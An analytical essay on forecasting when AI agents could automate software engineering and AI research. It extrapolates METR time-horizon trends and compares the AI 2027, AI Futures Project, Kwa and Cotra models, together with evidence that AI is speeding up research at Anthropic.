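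These estimates also grow more slowly than horizons. Anthropic's code output per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. In Kwa's simplest model, this implies that total output per researcher rose 1.8-fold in half a year, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2-fold. People still have to decide what to build and whether the result is good, and longer horizons speed up that work less.

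METR's November 2026 pilot, which found the 1.8-fold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, used random assignment again but gave everyone AI. Developers had much less reason to decline to take part, since nobody had to work without AI. They also could not withhold the work they expected AI to do best, because the task was fixed. METR counted only the time people were actively working, which suits work with agents better than the earlier trials' timing method because the time an agent runs unattended while its user does something else no longer counts.

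## Forecasting autonomous engineering from the trend

Most forecasts of when AI agents could do an engineer's job start by extending METR's trend line. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

months to a target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon).

Suppose the best 50% horizon is now 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for the best models in November 2026.

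| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 200 hours | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

METR's naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027, which agrees with the table. The date would be April 2027 with a doubling time of 2.1 months and November 2027 with one of 4.9 months, the two ends of the interval that Kinniment and colleagues gave. METR may struggle to check this forecast, because the longest tasks in TH2 are only 200 hours long.

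If the present horizon were really 20 hours, every date in the table would slip by one doubling time.

### The wait for higher reliability

An agent with a one-month 50% horizon still fails half of all month-long tasks. The extra wait until the horizon at a stricter threshold *p* reaches the same length is

delay = doubling time × log₂(*h*₅₀ / *h*ₚ),

where *h*₅₀ and *h*ₚ are one model's horizons at 50 percent and at *p*. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so 80 percent reliability comes about 9 months later at the fast doubling time and 17 months later at the slow one. Its extrapolated 99% horizon was 280 times shorter, which means a delay of about 29 or 57 months. Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 99 percent reliability around the end of 2029 or in late 2032.

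These delays assume that future models have success curves as steep as GPT-5's. For a success rate *p* and steepness *b*, the delay is the doubling time times ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*b*, so a flatter curve means a longer delay. With the curve of Claude Opus 4.6 and a 3.6-month doubling time, the delay is 12 months for 80% reliability and 40 months for 99%. If the hazard rate were constant instead, the 99% delay would be 22 months. Forecasts of near-perfect reliability are therefore much less certain than forecasts of the 50% horizon.

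### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the target for their 2025 forecast partly because Richard Ngo argued that a system able to outperform most experts given a month could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job the way they do.

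The 2025 paper "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" projected that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The long-run trend gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval beginning in mid-2028. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, though the researchers had little confidence in it.

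So far the faster trend has been more accurate. From 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one month by early 2028, before the forecast interval begins, even if the doubling time returned to seven months. The interval covered random variation in the tasks, runs and models, but not a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from the difference between their tasks and real work.

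*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) erred in the other direction. At the end of 2025, the best 80% horizon was 3.2 doublings below its accelerating curve, which is about a year of growth at four months per doubling. Its other predictions were more accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on the weighting, since a plain average over individual predictions already gave 75 percent in February. The scenario was also faster than the *AI 2027* team's median forecasts. The team had considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but thought a later date more likely than not.

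Ajeya Cotra's first forecast for 2026 was too low, and her second was apparently too high. On 14 January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, she considered this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

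The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the March guess may have started from too high a figure. With a doubling time of three months, 12 hours in February becomes about 120 hours by December, while the seven or eight hours that METR's alternative curves gave for Opus 4.6 become only 70 to 80.

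### From a horizon to an automated coder

Forecasting automated engineering also requires specifying how long a time horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, described a model built around this question in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system capable enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With this model, the group forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than with its previous one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

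The forecasters choose the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need and convert it into effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They then simulate when a developer will reach that level, allowing for AI's help with research along the way.

Daniel Kokotajlo originally required an 80% horizon of three working years for an Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

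Even a one-year requirement is very demanding, since Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A working year is 10.7 doublings longer. At four months per doubling, reaching it would take until September 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median, so his date requires the doublings to speed up. The table shows how much a small, steady change in the doubling time would matter, starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a first doubling of four months.

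| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a one-year 80% horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent shorter | 27 months | May 2028 |
| The same | 43 months | September 2029 |
| 10 percent longer | 71 months | January 2032 |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, lowering the required horizon from three years to one moves the forecast date only about six months earlier. The date shifts far more if each doubling takes 10 percent more or less time than the one before, and METR's data are too noisy to detect a change of that size.

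By August, the forecasters no longer relied mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date.

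Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to predict, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys had shown coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but Kokotajlo used a much lower figure, partly because METR's studies had found far smaller effects. The agreement between his three methods is weak confirmation because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the forecasters said they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

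### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time horizon paper, built a forecast that doesn't use horizons at all. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he pointed out that one parameter of the AI Futures model, which determines whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to pin that parameter down. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its main equations are

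research output = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

growth of *S* per year = research output × *S*^(1−β).

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so they finish the whole job twice as fast if AI can do half of the tasks, and 100 times as fast if it can do 99 percent. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows, so it approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

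A rough calculation shows where his date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026. At the middle of his ranges for this share and for the speed of automation, reaching 99 percent takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and reach that level in a little under six years. The full model also includes faster research from automation and slower growth in computing power after 2029. These partly offset each other, and the model's median date for 99 percent automation is 2032.

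Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, spent only about 15 hours on the work and didn't put much weight on the exact year. He also thought the model could hardly be tested on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He was more confident that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

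### If AI speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to expect horizons to grow faster than the present trend is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

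If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out step by step:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is the other. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.
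2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore put the present figure at about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Kwa's estimate from code output, for a few months earlier, was about 2.5. In his timelines model, a tenfold speed-up means that AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, which the rough calculation above puts at about the start of 2029. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached that level more than two years early. If 2.5 is closer to the truth, AI can do 60 percent of the tasks and Anthropic is less than a year ahead of the model.

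The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

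| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in self-reported labour speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
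| The AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of the four simple extrapolations uses time horizons. They also aren't independent, since several use the same self-reports or other evidence from Anthropic. To their credit, the forecasters said how badly their model had done. They estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

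The estimate behind these revisions is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, 1.4 would mean a 1.3-fold acceleration, close to what Greenblatt expected. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Because most of METR's best evidence is redacted, moving a forecast by a year or more requires a lot of trust in METR's judgment.

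If time horizons began to grow twice as fast, their doubling time would fall from 3.6 to 1.8 months, and a 40-hour horizon would reach a working year in 10 months instead of 20. METR's time horizon data don't show such a change yet. But forecasters who extend the current trend assume that AI's help with research won't grow any further, which seems unlikely while Anthropic's agents keep taking on more of the work.

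### The gap to real work

The dates given so far apply to tasks like METR's. If horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. The 18-fold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's delegated tasks at 50 percent reliability would delay the dates by 15 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by 29 months if they double every seven. Naam's ratio of 33, at 80 percent reliability, would make the delay three to six months longer.

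The gap may also be growing. The implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks doubled in about five months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach one month in about May 2029 and one year in late 2030. These dates are very rough, but they show that an agent could reach a one-month horizon on METR's suite nearly two years before it reaches one on the work that engineers delegate.

Agents have already passed that mark for some software. Cotra wrote in March that they seemed to have a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a compiler. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers an explanation. An agent can build a lot of software through a series of small improvements, but this works less well when the task needs clever ideas. Distributed systems and algorithm-heavy software are harder to build this way.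 Agents could therefore reach a month-long horizon years earlier for some kinds of engineering than for others.

Automating a year-long project also may not require a year-long horizon. Cotra pointed out that companies nearly always divide such projects into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces, and together they might make progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it worked for many projects, the AI Futures Project's one-year requirement would be far too strict. Requiring 80 hours instead of a year would remove 4.6 doublings and, at four months per doubling, bring the forecast date forward by about 18 months.

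### Steps that people still have to do

Agents that write code faster shorten only the coding part of a project. If coding takes 60 percent of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the whole project is only 2.5 times faster, and longer time horizons can't improve on that unless agents also take over some of the remaining 40 percent.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) make a similar point about cost in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They extended METR's trend since 2023, in which the time horizon doubles every 129 days, to ask when companies might build software with agents instead of buying it. A company that builds its own program has to pay not only for writing it but also for checking it, moving data, running and maintaining the program, and dealing with failures. Better agents should make the program cheaper to write, but it is an open question whether they will also make it cheaper to check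 and maintain. In one case they cite, a coding agent's scientific software passed its numerical tests, but a physicist then found that one calculation was physically invalid.

Market data from Malo and colleagues are consistent with a slow transition. In a survey of organizations, 32 percent of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents, yet purchased software gained a larger share of American investment. Malo and colleagues call their projection an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do, and the same caution applies to predictions about engineers' jobs. But AI companies have strong reasons to automate checking as well as coding, so the transition may take less time in AI research than in the rest of the economy.

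### How long computing power can keep growing

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if it grows too slowly, additional AI labour will achieve less and less. Davidson argues that the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic already rules out the strongest version of this objection, which some economists hold, but doesn't rule out a later shortage. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case developers would need more training compute to benefit from them, however much research their agents did. METR reported no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company redacted METR's analysis of that question.

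Growth in computing power may also slow after 2029, as Kwa's model assumes. This would hardly affect the fast extrapolation, in which the 50% horizon on METR's tasks reaches a working year by about July 2028. It would be more likely to delay the slower forecasts. With seven-month doublings, the horizon on METR's tasks would reach a working year in early 2030, after the slowdown had begun. The horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks would reach a year even later at its present growth rate.
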